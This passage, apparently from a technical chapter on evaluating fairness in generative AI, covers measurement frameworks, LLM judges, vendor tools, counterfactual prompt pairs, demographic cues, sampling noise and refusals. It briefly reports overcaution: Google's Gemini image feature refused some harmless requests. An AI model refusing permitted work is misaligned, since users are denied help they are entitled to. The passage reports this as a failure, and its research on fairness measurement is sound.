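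Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that testing generative systems is a measurement problem like the one social scientists have long faced with ideas such as democracy or ideology. They adapt a four-level framework from political science. Their example is text that demeans social groups, but the framework can also be applied to stereotyping in reference letters.

| Level | Stereotyping in reference letters |
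|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the word | Includes disputes over flattering stereotypes and over generalisations that are statistically true |
| Systematized concept: one explicit definition, tied to something observable | For example, a sentence that credits someone with warmth when nothing in their biography supports it |
| Measurement instruments: the means of measuring it | Rules for annotators, a classifier, a way to add up the results |
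| Measurements: the resulting numbers | For example, 1.4 such sentences per letter for women and 0.6 for men |

Going from the first level to the second is a decision about meaning, and people who know nothing about machine learning can take part in it and may even be better at it. Wallach and colleagues recall from their own work in industry that a definition of demeaning text left out calling disabled people "inspirational". Going from the second level to the third is a technical job. Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often jump from the first level straight to the third, so the definition is hidden in the software.

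Their main examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used collections of stereotypes for testing language models. Both give a general definition of a stereotype but leave the details to crowdworkers, people paid small amounts online to write or label examples. Workers may disagree about whether a factually true generalisation is a stereotype, and the resulting score mixes their views.

The framework also includes seven ways to check whether an instrument measures what it should. Several would reveal problems in the letter test. If the stereotype score rises and falls with negative sentiment, it is probably missing flattering stereotypes (a lack of discriminant validity). If the score differs from that of a second instrument built on the same definition, at least one of the instruments is faulty (a lack of convergent validity). Consequential validity concerns the effects of using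 the scores. If a company removes every sentence its scorer flags, it may also remove a disabled user's own account of discrimination.

Wallach and colleagues don't test whether teams that follow the framework get better measurements, and they concede that adopting it would be a lot of work. The framework can't settle whether a flattering stereotype should count in a measurement, but it requires teams to write down their answer, which would already improve on much current practice.

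### Language models as judges

Having people read thousands of letters is slow and expensive, so many teams now use a language model as the scorer. This model, called a judge, takes instructions and a text and returns a label or a score. Evidence suggests that judges match human scorers better than sceptics might expect, particularly with recent models and narrow questions.

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), labels from Claude Opus 4.8 matched a human's on 98.8% of 720 items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches, was 0.978 out of 1. The human, one of the paper's authors, knew its hypotheses but not the judge's labels. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two of the paper's authors labeled 150 responses for stereotypes and other features, and GPT-5.4-mini matched them almost as well as they matched each other. Mismatches on stereotype labels clustered in long-form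 text near the cut-off, where we would expect people to disagree too. *AccessEval* (2025), a test of bias about disability, found that three judges' fairness scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.86.

Other studies found a looser match between judges and people. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) compared a judge with people on 198 answers and found correlations of 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. The human annotators agreed with each other even less, probably because the researchers compared the judge with the average of three people's ratings, and averaging removes some of each person's noise. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that people's bias scores rose and fell with the judge's but covered a narrower range. Such a judge can still rank texts, but the gaps between its scores may not match the differences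 people perceive.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating agreement with people as proof that a judge works, because the human labels may be poor. Its main example is SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The original annotators rated "fluency" from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Later studies gave their judges other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One study confused a lack of fluency in writing with a speech disorder. The paper also cites evidence that judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions, and mix up separate criteria.

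Their argument also applies to human raters, since vague criteria produce bad labels whoever applies them. It is a good reason to define the concept first, but a weaker reason to prefer human raters to LLM judges.

In fairness testing, a judge can agree with people very well on average and still make more mistakes about one group than another, as the invented scorer did. Eloundou and colleagues found something similar when they studied how ChatGPT responds to users with different names. They gave a language model pairs of responses to the same request, one for each name, and asked whether the pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's for gender, but less strongly for race. The study generally found lower rates of harmful stereotypes for race than for gender, but the researchers warn that readers must take the judge's weaker performance on race into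 account. The lower rates may mean that ChatGPT stereotypes less by race, or that the judge misses more of the racial stereotypes.

Unlike a simple count, their method has some protection against the judge's false alarms. It subtracts reversed stereotypes (Mary gets the engineering advice and John the nursing advice) from ordinary ones, so false alarms cancel out if they are equally common in both directions.

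Spelling can also mislead a judge. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation to texts without adding, removing or reordering their content words. Judges that had found no bias in the clean version then often reported some. The effect grew as the text became more corrupted, which looks more like confusion than the discovery of a bias the judges had overlooked. The noise was artificial, so the size of the effect on real users' writing is unknown. But if one group's texts contain more informal spelling, a judge with this weakness would report more bias in them even when there is none.

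A high agreement figure is a reason to try a judge, but before trusting its comparisons between groups, a team needs to have people label a sample from each group and measure the judge's error rates in each.

### Two products that turn text into labels

Companies now include scorers in the responsible-AI tools they sell or give away. In February 2025, the Indian technology company Infosys released its open-source Responsible AI Toolkit, which it describes as a collection of technical guardrails for security, privacy, fairness and explainability. At the launch, AIwire (2025) reported that the toolkit uses specialised AI models and algorithms to detect problems such as biased output, harmful content, hallucinations and privacy breaches.

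AIF360's users supply the labels, whereas a detector of biased output has to produce them, which is harder. A customer would want to know what definition of bias the detector applies, and how often it misjudges text about each group, before acting on the number of biased outputs it finds.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), documents its scorers in unusual detail. Its older tool, SageMaker Clarify, computes group fairness metrics and SHAP explanations for tabular models. In April 2024, AWS announced in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify now supports foundation model evaluations* that Clarify could also evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative systems. The foundation model evaluations rely on an open-source library called fmeval.

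In the library's toxicity test, a classifier scores each generated text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic), and the test reports the average. In one example in AWS's *Toxicity*, a story about an armed robbery scores 0.001 because its language is clean. The built-in classifiers work only in English, and according to the page, their scores "may be biased or unreliable".

The stereotyping test described in AWS's *Prompt stereotyping* checks which of two ready-made sentences a model rates as more probable, such as "My mom spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving" and the same sentence with "dad", rather than scoring generated text. A model that rates the more stereotypical sentence as more probable half of the time gets 0.5, which counts as unbiased.

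This avoids scorer error, but it has other weaknesses. The model may assign one sentence a higher probability only because "mom" is a more common word than "dad" in that position. By default the test samples only 100 records, so a model with no preference could easily score anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The built-in sentences come from CrowS-Pairs, and AWS warns that some pairs are invalid and that the stereotypes are American. The test also doesn't show what the model would write in a reference letter.

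Amazon's newer service, Bedrock Evaluations, uses a language model as the judge. According to AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge*, a generator model answers a set of prompts, and an evaluator model scores each answer and explains the score. Stereotyping is one of the built-in metrics.

AWS publishes the instructions for one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4, in *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*. The judge must look for "bias or stereotypical content against a certain group of people" and answer yes or no, which the service converts to 1 or 0. The instructions don't define a stereotype, but a plain refusal counts as no, and a response that states a stereotype and then rejects it counts as yes. A model that refused every request would therefore get a perfect score, and a letter that mentioned a prejudice to praise Kelly for overcoming it could count against the model.

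In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the service has an instrument without a full systematized concept, and its documents are not quite consistent about what the instrument should detect. AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* says the metric covers stereotypes of any kind, positive or negative. The phrase "against a certain group" suggests something narrower, so whether "warm and caring" qualifies is left to each judge model. Customers who want another definition have been able to write a custom metric in Bedrock since April 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock RAG and Model Evaluations now support custom metrics* (2025).

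Even with a better definition, the judge would still score one prompt and one response at a time, which is a major problem for the letters. A letter that calls Kelly well-liked is fair on its own, as is one that calls Joseph a natural leader. The unfairness is in the pattern across many letters, so a judge that scores them separately can give every one a 0. To find the pattern, a team has to group the scores itself and measure something that can differ between groups, such as the share of agentic sentences.

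Amazon has since separated its tools for tabular and generative models. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, it closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, although existing customers can keep using it. For generative models, it points customers to Bedrock Evaluations or to fmeval, which still works without Clarify. It states that Bedrock Evaluations does not replace bias detection for tabular models, and advises customers to calculate those metrics themselves with ordinary data-analysis software, since they are just "standardized arithmetic". That is true when every row has a label and a decision, but with generated text, most of the difficulty is in obtaining the values to calculate with.

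### Were tabular labels any better?

A defender of the older toolkits could reply that tabular labels were often poor too, like the biased managers' reviews in Fairlearn's résumé example. Wallach and colleagues agree that a commonly used label can lack proper validation, and say their framework also applies to other kinds of machine learning. A team that trusted a "qualified" column without asking where it came from made much the same mistake as one that trusts a judge.

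The reply works for equalized odds and calibration, which a biased Y can distort in a hiring model too, but not for demographic parity, which doesn't use Y. The invented firm knew exactly how many people its model had selected, 210 from group A and 155 from group B, and those counts would be right even if every entry in the "qualified" column were wrong. With reference letters, the scorer supplies the outcome, so its mistakes affect demographic parity too.

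Some tabular labels can also be checked against later events. A bank eventually finds out whether the people it lent to repaid their loans. No later event will show whether Kelly's letter contained a stereotype. Researchers could track whether she got the job, but that would measure the letter's effect, mixed with the effects of her grades, her interview and the other applicants.

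## Identifying the affected groups in open-ended text and images

Anyone testing a generative model for fairness first has to decide whose group to look at. In the invented firm's table, the group column described the applicant. The recruiter who ran the model also had a sex, a race and an age, but the table didn't need to include them because an applicant got the same score whoever ran the model. A generative model takes its request from a user, often in the user's own words, and may then write about a second person, draw a third and rely on the work of thousands of others.

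### One request, four groups of people

Suppose Lakisha, a physics professor, types this into a chatbot: "Write a short profile of my student Emily, who won our department's prize, and add a picture of a physicist at work." The names come from an example by Eloundou and colleagues, in which Lakisha uses a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily. They note that the chat also affects Emily, the university that receives the letter, and people's ideas about gender in academia.

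| Whose group | Fairness question | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The user, Lakisha | Would a professor from another group get an equally good profile? | Change the cues to the user's identity and keep Emily |
| The person written about, Emily | Would the profile give Joseph more credit for leadership? | Change the student's name and keep the user |
| The person depicted, an imaginary physicist | Who appears when the request leaves the physicist's looks open? | Generate many pictures and compare the mix with a target |
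| The authors whose work the system used | Do writers and photographers from some groups lose readers, credit or income? | Find out whose work the system used and who benefited |

A system can be fair to its users but unfair to the people it writes about or the groups it portrays in images. For example, it could write equally good profiles for every professor who asks and about every student, yet draw only men as physicists. A claim that a model is fair to women therefore has to specify whether it covers women as users, as subjects of text, or as a group portrayed in images.

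A physicist in a generated picture doesn't exist, so no record gives the person's sex or race, and a scorer has to guess from the image. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, point out that many generated images don't clearly show a particular race or ethnicity. Even if every guess were correct, the scorer would still need something to compare the results with. A hiring test can compare the people selected with the people who applied, but a generated picture has no pool of applicants. Image searches also lack an obvious comparison. When someone searches for pictures of a CEO, women could appear in half of the results, or in the same proportion as among CEOs where the searcher lives.

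### Counterfactual prompt pairs

To test fairness to the user or the person written about, teams usually compare a counterfactual prompt pair, two prompts that differ only in a cue to a protected attribute, such as a name. To test fairness to Emily, the person written about, a team changes "Emily" to "Joseph" in the request. To test fairness to Lakisha, the user, it instead changes the user name that the chatbot has stored. Social scientists have long tested people in the same way. Eloundou and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applicants with names like Emily or Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

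The method fills the missing group column, because the tester chooses the cue. It also avoids the need for a correct answer, since the team only has to know whether the output changes. Because a model picks its words at random, the team generates several answers to each prompt, scores them and computes:

difference = average over all prompts of (mean score with cue *a* − mean score with cue *b*)

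A difference is unfair only if the attribute should not matter. Some symptoms mean different things in women and men, so a chatbot that ignored sex when someone described them would give bad advice. Tests of this kind therefore need either questions whose answers don't depend on the attribute or a judgement about which differences are harmful.

### Fairness to the user

Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to the person using a chatbot "first-person fairness". Most earlier research studied fairness to people judged by a system, such as loan applicants, but someone is more likely to use ChatGPT for help with their own résumé than to screen other people's. At the time of the 2024 study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

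The researchers took the opening messages of 1.1 million real chats and had six OpenAI models answer them as if users with different names had sent them. They sorted the messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They found no statistically significant difference in response quality between genders or races. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs for a random sample of English prompts, but the rate varied by task. When users asked for a story, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task.

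The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward responses they prefer. The final models' rates of harmful gender stereotypes were about a third to a twelfth of the earlier rates. The older toolkits' training methods, by contrast, need labelled decisions.

OpenAI still used a version of the test for GPT-5.6, a model family from 2026. The simulated user says hello and gives a typically male or female name, then asks for something like a fairy tale, and GPT-4o rates the responses for harmful differences. The test uses more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because they had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI divides the result by ten. This assumes the prompts are also ten times more likely than ordinary ones to produce bias in the new model, but a newer model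 may show bias on different prompts. The test also covers only two genders and signals them only by name.

Studies that reveal the user's identity in other ways have found larger problems. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model all answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), several models answered questions about emotions less accurately when given a stored profile of a user who was Muslim, non-binary or over 65. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 changed their answers with the user's ethnicity and gender in all five applications tested, including medical advice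 and eligibility for government benefits.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because the studies used different models, attributes and questions. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, which can reveal a drop in accuracy that a judge rating open-ended answers might miss. But the studies also differed in how they gave the models information about the user, and two large experiments from 2026 found that this difference alone can change the result.

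### What a name or a dialect carries with it

When someone changes the sex column in the What-If Tool, every other column stays the same. In text, it is harder to change one attribute in isolation because words carry other associations. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four common ways of signalling that a user is Black.

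| Cue | Example | What else it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The chatbot's memory says that the user is called Tyrone | Social class and other attributes |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" | Formality, region, different grammar in the request itself |
| Chat history | An earlier question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | Topic, length, style |
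| Explicit statement | The chatbot's memory says that the user is a Black male | Little else, but users rarely provide it this way |

The researchers used questions about health, salaries and the law whose right answers don't depend on the user's race or gender. A typical question is whether two days of unexplained weight loss is a reason to see a doctor. They ran 14.8 million prompts through GPT-5.2 and two small open models. For each cue, they measured how much it shifted the answer to each question, then checked whether different cues shifted the same answers in the same direction.

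Three lists of names gave almost identical results, with a correlation of 0.99. Names and explicit statements correlated at 0.84, but the dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49 on average. The cue mattered more than the group. Answers to Black and white users with the same kind of cue correlated at 0.98, while answers to the same group with different kinds of cue correlated at 0.66.

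Some conclusions about bias changed direction depending on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue showed Black users getting significantly higher outcomes than white users and another showed the opposite. About a third of the single-cue tests for race disagreed with the majority of cues for the same model and topic. This figure measures how often cues disagree. Tonneau and colleagues take it as the share of cases in which an audit would get the direction wrong, which assumes that the majority of cues is right.

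The models often didn't recognise the cues. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified 99% of users explicitly described as Black, but only about 10% of those who wrote in dialect and between 9% and 36% of those with typically Black names, depending on the list. A test based on names may therefore find little bias because the model hasn't connected the name with a group. OpenAI's low rates are thus less reassuring for users whose writing makes their identity obvious.

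OLMo 2, one of the small models, never inferred that a dialect speaker was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers. It may have been responding to the grammar. Reading difficulty, which differs between the cues, predicted the answers for every model and topic.

A researcher who wants to know whether a model discriminates by race will see grammar as a confounding factor, but the cause matters less to users. If people who write in African American English get worse medical advice, they are worse off whether the model has inferred their race or merely handles their grammar badly. Dialect pairs are therefore a good way to test whether people who write in that dialect get equal service, though a poor way to find the cause of a racial gap. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users provide and reporting each result separately,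 because an average would hide differences between the results.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with seven models, six cues and about 10.5 million responses. They tested for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, 24 combinations in all. They found a statistically significant difference in only one combination when the cue was a name in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts), but in 20 when the user stated the attribute outright. A company could choose either method in good faith and find almost no differences or many, depending on its choice.

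Weeber and colleagues consider real people's chat histories the most realistic of their cues, and these gave significant differences in nine combinations. Another cue reproduced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. The researchers suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request to take the attribute into account. If so, the 20 differences overstate the bias most users would encounter, since few people state their race before asking about a salary. The chat history results are limited too, because the researchers didn't control what the conversations were about. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the counts may not hold for current ones.

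Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, propose that anyone publishing a fairness test state how they built its pairs and what they did about such hidden cues. Readers need to see the actual wording of prompts, whereas for a table the column name is usually enough.

### One target for every picture

Counterfactual pairs are less useful for images of people when the request doesn't mention a group. The developer instead needs a target for who should appear. Google's experience in February 2024 shows how a sensible target can fail in cases its designers didn't anticipate.

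In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app. Users soon found that it inaccurately showed people of various ethnicities in historical scenes. According to Anthis and colleagues, the examples included soldiers and political figures from periods of American and European history when almost all of them were white men. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the images went viral and that on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

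The next day, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests, which is a separate fairness problem.

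A test that counted people across all pictures could have missed the failure, or even given it a better score. Suppose a team generates 500 pictures of dog walkers and 500 of eighteenth-century British admirals, and wants each of four ethnic groups to make up 25% of the people shown.

| | System that varies every picture | System that follows the context |
|---|---|---|
| Dog walkers | 125 from each group | 125 from each group |
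| Admirals | 125 from each group | 500 white |
| White share overall | 25% | 62.5% |
| Meets the target | Yes | No |

The system that makes Gemini's mistake satisfies demographic parity, while the one that gets both kinds of picture right does not. The same problem would arise in hiring if applicants for unrelated jobs were pooled, but a hiring model usually deals with one job and one pool of applicants. An image generator receives a mix of requests for people in unrelated roles, such as dog walkers and admirals.

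Raghavan promised significant improvement and extensive testing before the feature returned, but gave no details of the tests. Google restored pictures of people in late August 2024 with a newer image model, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers writing in English. There was still little public evidence about fairness. Vladimirova and colleagues found that the model card, or descriptive document, for the later Gemini 3 Pro emphasises safety and review processes. They cite it among several reports whose evidence on bias is hard to compare across systems.

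### Is a fair language model impossible?

Anthis and colleagues use the Gemini case in a broader argument, revised in 2025. They argue in four steps that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair in the strict senses developed for narrower systems.

One definition of fairness holds that a model is fair if it never sees the protected attribute. A developer working with a table can delete that column, but in text the attribute can appear throughout. For example, a sentence might say that a woman called Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the grammar, and replacing it with "a country" hides that the trip was easy because Alice speaks the language of Brazil. Less direct clues, such as an author's choice of pronouns, are even harder to find and remove, and language models can guess people's age, location and gender from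 their Reddit posts.

The people who supply content are another affected group. Researchers who study search engines ask whether businesses and websites get a fair share of users' attention. That question still makes sense when someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, because the user will then visit one. But someone who asks how to roast coffee beans may get a complete answer and never visit the websites that supplied the information. If none of those sites gets any visitors, their shares are equal, so a metric that compares the shares is no longer useful.

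Different uses need different treatment of the same attribute. A lender should ignore gender, a doctor may need to know about a pregnancy, and an email about sexism at work makes no sense without gender. Different populations also need separate tests. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on.

Combinations of attributes add to the work. Six attributes with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. A team that wanted people to label 200 texts for each combination would need 819,200 labelled texts for one use, and more than eight million for ten uses.

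Finally, a system can be unfair even if each model in it is fair. Suppose two screening models each approve half of the applicants in group A and half in group B, and a firm hires only people whom both approve. In group A the models approve the same people, so 50% are hired. In group B their choices are unrelated, so only 25% are hired. Each model satisfies demographic parity, but the combination has a selection-rate ratio of 0.5. Many generative products combine models in a similar way, for example when a language model passes a request to an image model.

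### What the argument rules out

The argument makes a good case against certifying a model as fair to everyone in every use, but it doesn't prove that a system can't be fair in a particular use. Anthis and colleagues concede that they didn't develop their claims mathematically, that new frameworks might avoid the problems, and that they haven't measured how far a real system could satisfy the existing metrics. They also recommend tests for specific contexts, which would be pointless if fairness were impossible in all of them.

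Much of the argument also applies to tabular models. The 2021 proof isn't specific to language models, and a hiring model that is fair in one city may be unfair in another. The example of the two screening models involves no generated text. It shows that a team has to test the finished product as well as its parts, which the team can do whenever it can run the product.

Deleting the protected attribute was a weak safeguard even in tables, as the example of postcodes showed, so losing it matters less than it first appears to. Anthis and colleagues recall the Apple Card, whose customers complained that wives got much lower credit limits than their husbands, although the bank said that it didn't use gender. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a partial substitute, which leaves the training data unchanged and neutralises identity details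 in the user's request when the answer doesn't depend on them. In the paper's experiments, this substantially reduced bias without making the answers worse. The method works only on details that the user states explicitly, so it wouldn't help someone whose dialect affects the answer.

The 4,096 combinations are less of an obstacle than they seem. The invented firm would have faced the same number if it had recorded six such attributes, and with only 1,000 applicants, at least three quarters of its groups would have been empty. A team testing a language model can write prompts for every combination, and Tonneau and colleagues' 14.8 million prompts would allow more than 3,600 for each. The main limit is the number of people available to check the scorer. A team can start with the 24 single values and the 240 combinations of two, then look more closely where it finds a gap. This approach could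 miss a harm that appears only when three or more attributes combine. But testing all 4,096 combinations separately at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 205 false alarms even if the model treated everyone the same.

The harder problem is that a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. A hospital that builds a product on such a model can test that product, but it may know little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know how the hospital uses it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes dividing the work accordingly. Developers would disclose whom they supply and would study how their training decisions affect fairness. Companies that deploy the models would disclose how they personalise answers and would test for fairness in their own setting.

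That division helps less with a chatbot that people use directly, because nobody knows the use until the request arrives. OpenAI's researchers had millions of real requests to work from, but their 66 tasks covered only about 30% of them. For the rest, they relied on a random sample of all chats. Such a sample gives an average, which can hide a problem in one task, as the overall rate below 0.1% hid the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories.

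## How prompts, sampling and refusals change a fairness result

The invented firm's 1,000 applicants are a sample from a population. If that population doesn't change much, the firm can use the 42% selection rate for group A to predict next year's, and calculate how far off the prediction is likely to be.

Researchers usually write the prompts for a fairness test themselves instead of sampling them from real use. To test a language model for religious bias, for example, a researcher might write requests for job references or short stories. The researcher usually doesn't know how often users make such requests, and the average result depends on how many of each kind are on the list. OpenAI could draw on more than a million real chats for its study of users' names, but most outside researchers have no such records.

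Fairness research on tabular data had a milder form of this problem. Much of it relied on a few old public datasets, such as the 1994 US census, which no longer represent the people a bank will serve. But a bank could fix that by using its own records.

### One model, four kinds of prompt

Vladimirova and colleagues measured how much the choice of prompts matters by testing a single small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with different prompts. Every prompt described a person from one of four groups (Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women) who worked as a CEO, nurse, engineer or teacher. The prompts belonged to four prompt families, each a set of differently worded requests for the same kind of output: a description of a job applicant, a story, bullet points about an incident at work, or a human-resources (HR) memo assessing a candidate.

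Each family had five wordings, which gave 320 prompts. The researchers ran each prompt with five random seeds (numbers that determine the random draws) at each of two temperatures, 0.2 and 0.7, which produced 3,200 outputs. A simple program flagged every output that contained at least one of 12 words, such as "submissive", "fanatical", "traditional" or "quiet".

| Share of outputs flagged | Job applicant | Story | Work incident | HR memo | All four |
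|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 6.5% | 21.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| Muslim men | 1.5% | 23.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 10.4% |
| Christian women | 3.0% | 18.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Muslim women | 0.5% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 5.3% |

An auditor who flags any group above 5% would flag all four groups after testing with stories, but none after testing with HR memos.

These figures come from the tables in the paper's appendix, which are more reliable than its summaries. In one caption, every gap between groups is given as at or below 5%, but the largest is given as six percentage points. The tables show two gaps above five points when all the prompts are combined: 5.1 points for the stereotype words and 6.0 for titles such as "Mr." and "Ms."

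Some of the difference between stories and memos is scorer error rather than unfairness. The 5% rule compares each group with a fixed threshold, not with the other groups, and stories exceed it for every group. Stories are longer, at about 130 words instead of about 100, and some of the 12 words are ordinary in fiction. For example, the scorer counts a nurse walking down a quiet corridor as a stereotype.

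But comparisons between the groups also change. The gap between the highest and lowest group is 3.5 points for HR memos and 11.5 for work incidents. Christian men have the highest rate as job applicants and the lowest in HR memos. Changing the occupation can also reverse a result. Among CEOs, the program flagged 12% of outputs about Muslim men and 3% of those about Christian men. Among nurses, it flagged 5.5% for Muslim men and 15% for Christian men.

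The last column of the table weights each family equally, which no real product would do. Suppose a recruiting company uses the model for applicant descriptions 90% of the time and for HR memos 10%. With those weights, the rate is 5.9% for Christian men and 1.8% for Muslim men, which reverses the order in the last column. A team that knows how people will use its product can choose the weights, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to guess them or publish the results for each family separately.

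Temperature had a smaller effect overall, but it could still change a verdict. Across all four families, the rate for Muslim women rose from 4.3% at the low temperature to 6.3% at the higher one, crossing the 5% line. The clean result for HR memos also depends on averaging the two settings, because the rate for Muslim men was 7% at the low temperature and 1% at the higher one.

### How much of a gap is chance?

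Some gaps would appear even if the model treated every group alike. Suppose the true rate is 5% in both groups and a team has 200 independent outputs for each. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.022

and 1.96 times that is about 4.3 percentage points. In 95 tests out of 100, the measured gap would fall within 4.3 points of zero in either direction. Halving this margin takes four times as many outputs.

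Each family's percentages in the table above also rest on 200 outputs per group, but those outputs aren't independent. They come from 20 prompts (five wordings for each of four occupations), with ten outputs per prompt. If a prompt leads the model to write about an emotional nurse once, it will probably do so again. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview ten people in each of 20 villages instead of 200 people across the country. Their usual correction is

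effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of outputs, m is the number per prompt, and ρ measures how alike the outputs from one prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than outputs from different prompts) to 1 (identical scores). If ρ is 0.3, the 200 outputs are worth about 54 independent ones, and the margin grows from 4.3 points to 8.2. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 20.

Running the same prompts more often soon adds little precision. With 20 prompts and a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 67, even with a million outputs. A team with a fixed budget should therefore write more prompts before it adds more seeds.

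Paired prompts help somewhat. Vladimirova and colleagues used the same 20 prompts for every group and changed only the description of the person, so any effect the wording has on all groups equally cancels out when the groups are compared. The correction above doesn't account for this, so it may overstate the margin. But the reversal between CEOs and nurses suggests that a prompt doesn't always affect the groups equally.

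The paper has little evidence on random seeds. In a separate run with one wording per family, the highest group's rate varied between 9.4% and 12.5% across five seeds. That run had only 32 outputs per group for each seed, so the entire range is the difference between three flagged outputs and four.

The same caution applies to the paper's second experiment, in which a Mistral model had to guess which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and which was an assistant. One version of the prompt added that Elena likes birdwatching and Philippe doesn't like travelling. At the low temperature, the model chose Elena as manager in 25 of 50 answers and Philippe in 13. At the higher temperature, it chose Elena in 13 and Philippe in 14. Because Philippe led by only one answer, it would be safer to conclude that Elena's lead disappeared than to call this a flipped verdict, as Vladimirova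 and colleagues do. The model's reasons also varied. It described birdwatching as a hobby for people who stay near home in one answer and as often requiring travel in another.

A team can estimate a baseline for noise by repeating a prompt without changing the group. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) did this for models that grade call-centre workers. Changing details about identity altered 10.57% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts, against a baseline of zero, so those details appear to explain all the altered verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88% of its verdicts, but its baseline was 9%. Without the baselines, the two models would have seemed about equally unfair.

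### How often rewording matters

Other studies disagree about how fragile fairness results are. The most worrying evidence concerns the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some questions don't reveal who did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) changed superficial features of the prompts and found that this could change how models ranked on fairness. For one model, GLM 4.7 Flash, the most biased score in a single category was 57 times the least biased. A ratio that large can arise when the smaller score is close to zero, as with 5.7 and 0.1. But the direction of the bias also reversed in several categories, which is a problem whatever the ratio.

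Three studies found that fairness results were more stable when wording changed. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested how models' decisions in moral dilemmas changed when they were told who a person was. Rewording the question changed the size of the bias in six models, but decisions still shifted against people far more often than in their favour. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) asked models about photographs, for instance whether a person had wavy hair. Fairness results stayed broadly the same under two rewordings, apart from a few extreme cases. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) compared 26 pairs of very similar sentences and found that the differences in wording had only a limited effect on its fairness score.

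These results contradict the Qwen experiment less than they seem to. All three studies kept the task the same and changed the wording slightly, and two of them used small samples (20 dilemmas and 26 pairs). The largest differences in the Qwen experiment appeared when the task changed from a memo to a story. Vladimirova and colleagues write that their proposal would be less urgent if large studies showed stable conclusions across prompt families, but none of the three studies tested that.

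### What happens to refusals

Generative models also refuse some requests. A stereotype scorer cannot measure anything useful in a reply like "I can't help with that", and according to Vladimirova and colleagues, many audits silently drop such replies as missing data. This problem seldom arose with the older toolkits, because a shortlisting model gives every applicant a score.

Suppose a team asks a chatbot for wedding speeches, 1,000 for couples from each of two religious groups.

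| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 20 | 120 |
| Answered | 980 | 880 |
| Answers with a stereotype | 49 | 44 |
| Stereotype rate, refusals dropped | 5.0% | 5.0% |
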